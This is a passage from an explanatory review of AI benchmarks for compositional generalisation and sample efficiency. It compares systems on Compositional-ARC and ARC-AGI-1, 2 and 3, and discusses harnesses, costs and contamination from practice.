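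For test-time training, Franzen and colleagues' software trains the model further on the solved examples that come with the test problems before generating an answer. It never trains on the answer to the query. This changes the 8-billion-weight model's weights to fit the examples, whereas the meta-learned network reads the study examples as input and its weights stay fixed. Before the extra training, the larger model's most common error was to apply just one of the three transformations. Afterwards, its errors most often involved two, which means it had learned to combine transformations but sometimes left one out.

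The model improved from 0.7% to 78.2%, but whether 12 examples were enough to teach it composition depends on how the training grouped them. If it pooled the study examples from the whole test set, the model trained on 8,546 × 12 = 102,552 solved pairs, which is closer to the meta-learned network's experience than to learning from 12 examples. The model had already trained on a wide range of similar puzzles, including 1,000 extra generated examples for each puzzle in the original corpus. The software also created altered copies of the examples, produced several candidate answers and chose among them.

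Mondorf and colleagues say the small network and the 8-billion-weight model perform comparably. This is true on this split, but the small network's average over the four splits is higher than its score here (86.7%), and the larger model's average could differ from its score too.

The three general-purpose models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date. Later models have done better on related problems, as Gemini 3 Pro did on COGITAO.

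### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Compositional-ARC borrows its format from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, published by François Chollet in 2019 and now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a different rule for changing a coloured grid. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after the change, and must apply the same rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format with harder rules.

The ARC-AGI puzzles were not built from a fixed list of elementary relations. Vakde observes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept the evaluation puzzles require also appears in the training puzzles, which suggests that solving them mostly means recombining known concepts. But the benchmark doesn't withhold particular combinations from training, and Mondorf and colleagues believe their variant of it is the first designed to test compositional generalisation. An ARC-AGI score therefore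 measures how well a system learns new rules from few examples, but not how much it relied on familiar parts.

Scores have risen very quickly. In the 2025 competition, the best entry solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles for $0.20 each, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's entry won the 2026 competition with 91.25% and four teams passed 85%. Competition entries run without internet access, so they can't use the largest commercial models.

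Ordinary commercial models have also become cheap. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that the model scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.02 per puzzle and 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.04. At its lowest reasoning setting, it scored 84% and 46%. The extra reasoning added 5 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 15 on the harder ARC-AGI-2 without any extra examples, so computation can partly make up for a shortage of examples.

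*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries. Several copies of a language model with 176 billion weights independently write and test programs that transform the grids. Another stage inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The entry scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 competition's public leaderboard, using four modest graphics processors for up to 12 hours.

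Writing programs provides reusable parts without designing a new network. The operations in a programming language keep their meaning in any combination, while a network's internal representations often don't. The system can also run a program on the solved examples and discard it if it gets one wrong. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum's model of handwriting also used programs, but they had to supply its parts by hand, while the language model learned how to program from its training data.

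### Small models trained on the puzzles themselves

A large model that learns a task from a few examples has already had an enormous amount of pretraining, so smaller systems give a cleaner measure of sample efficiency. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition, highlights networks that achieved competitive results with about 7 million weights and no pretraining. According to ARC Prize, the competition's top paper award went to Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks*, which describes one such network. A recursive network runs the same few layers repeatedly, improving a draft answer each time, so it can perform a long computation with few weights.

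Vakde's network is an ordinary small transformer that starts from random weights when the test begins. It trains on the solved pairs from about 1,000 puzzles, including those it will be tested on, with only the answers to the test grids hidden. Each puzzle has its own learned vector, which the network adds to its input. This lets the shared weights store what the puzzles have in common and each vector store what is specific to one rule.

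The vector works much like CVR's rule token, but CVR's networks needed hundreds of examples per rule. An ARC-AGI puzzle has only a few, so Vakde's network depends much more on what it learns from the other puzzles.

The network solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and 7% of ARC-AGI-2's. Vakde reports that the ARC-AGI-1 score matches that of the recursive networks. The whole run took an hour and a half on one graphics card and cost 67 cents. That includes all of the network's training, whereas DeepSeek's two cents per puzzle covers only the use of an already trained model.

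AlexNot, the system in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the solved examples, and hand-written pattern-matchers suggest promising ones. The table compares it with the other systems, but the scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences mean little.

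| System | What it has before it meets the puzzles | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vakde's transformer | Random weights | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | Hand-written pattern-matchers | – | 13.3% |
| 2026 network with 76 million weights | No pretrained weights | – | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Large-scale pretraining | 89.0% | 61.4% |

AlexNot's score is equivalent to solving 16 of 120 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. It learns each puzzle's rule only from that puzzle's examples, so it is the most sample-efficient system here if we count only the examples it learns from. However, its designers had to decide in advance which patterns to look for. Combined with the neural network that won in 2025, it reached 31.5% on the competition leaderboard, which suggests that the two methods solve partly different sets of puzzles.

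The score Faisal reports for the 76-million-weight network is well above the previous year's winning score of 24%, although the two scores come from different leaderboards. "Trained from scratch" means the network started without pretrained weights, but it could still have trained on many artificial puzzles. Without knowing how many, we can't tell whether the network is more efficient or just trained on more puzzles.

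### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent receives a 64 × 64 grid of colour numbers and a list of permitted actions. It isn't told what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. It has to learn the rules by experimenting, and each example uses up a move.

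The scoring compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. A score of 100% means matching or beating that baseline on every level. This measures sample efficiency more directly than any of the earlier benchmarks, though the count also includes the moves needed to carry out a plan once the player understands the game.

At first, the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, with GPT-5.5 at 0.43% and Opus 4.7 at 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In this sense, the best model now learns from less experience than people do.

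Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Its "provider adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table combines ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra with Faisal's figures for the other models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
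|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored very differently depending on the harness, even though its weights stayed the same. It scored 13.3% on the public games in the official setup. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), this setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed long histories, the score rose to 38.3%. It rose to 95.4% with Schema, a harness by Zeng and colleagues, but Schema replayed the games the model did badly on, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result.

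Schema has the model write the rules of the game as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and plan its moves by running the program. In the official setup, the model lost its reasoning after every move, so it wasted actions working out the rules repeatedly. Its low score there was therefore not due to a limit on what it could learn from a few moves.

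According to The Decoder, Chollet accepts settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark, as long as the settings and costs are clearly reported. That seems a reasonable standard for comparing products. Both columns of the table are useful for comparing learners, because the difference between them shows how much a model's efficiency depends on its memory.

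With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. The whole test cost $48,090 at medium effort and $26,098 at maximum effort, because the model finished the games in fewer actions when it thought for longer. ARC Prize also observed that GPT-6 Astra described unfamiliar games as sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking their state. That looks like reasoning with reusable parts, but ARC Prize's description of the model's written reasoning doesn't prove that those parts produced its moves.

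A system can reach scores of this kind without test-time training. Frieder's system, which scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard, trains no weights on the test games. It tries short sequences of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. One submission switched to different weights after six hours, but those weights came from earlier training.

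### Seeing, inferring and having practised

High scores on ARC-AGI are weak evidence about vision. Language models can receive the grids as numbers, so they don't have to find an object's edges or decide whether two hand-drawn outlines match. Adding pictures can lower accuracy even on these simple grids. When Mondorf and colleagues added an image to the written version of the three-example task, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 22.3% to 19.4% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 30.1% to 17.2%.

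Same-different problems depend more on perception, because the rule is trivial once the outlines are clear. Pretrained vision models have a mixed record on them. In Puebla and Bowers' experiments, a CLIP transformer did only slightly better than a ResNet-50 on unfamiliar shapes, and on CVR even pretrained networks did far worse than people with 20 examples. Fu and colleagues tested multimodal models before the recent progress on ARC-AGI. That progress is a reason to expect better results from current models, but confirming this would require new tests on images.

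A model can also have all the information it needs and still fail to infer the rule. In Compositional-ARC, o3-mini solved 64% of problems when three examples showed the required combination of three transformations, but 0.5% when it had to combine the transformations itself. The grids were equally easy to read in both conditions. In more than 30% of its errors in the harder condition, it applied only one transformation. Zeng and colleagues' Schema also separates perception from rule inference. The model first determines which parts of the grid count as objects, then searches for the rules that change them.

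Practice on similar tasks is the hardest factor to rule out. *ARC Prize 2025* concludes that the leading models at the time could reason only in areas their knowledge already covered, and that this had led to new kinds of benchmark contamination. Developers can train a model on thousands of puzzles in the same style even when a hidden test set keeps it from memorising the answers. The generators for Raven-style matrices have been public for years, so a high score there could also come from practice. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of GPT-6 Astra's rise on ARC-AGI-3 came from better general reasoning and how much from practice on similar games.

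Practice is a legitimate way to succeed at these tasks, and people may rely on it heavily too. But a score of 90% or 100% that comes from practice may not predict how well a model will do on an unfamiliar kind of problem. CVR's generator could help separate the possibilities, because it has a full description of every scene. An experimenter could give a current model each problem both as images and as a list of outlines, sizes and positions, first with the rule stated and then without it. A model that succeeds only with the lists has trouble perceiving the images, and one that succeeds only when told the rule has trouble inferring it. To test for practice, the experimenter would have to add elementary relations invented after the model's training ended.
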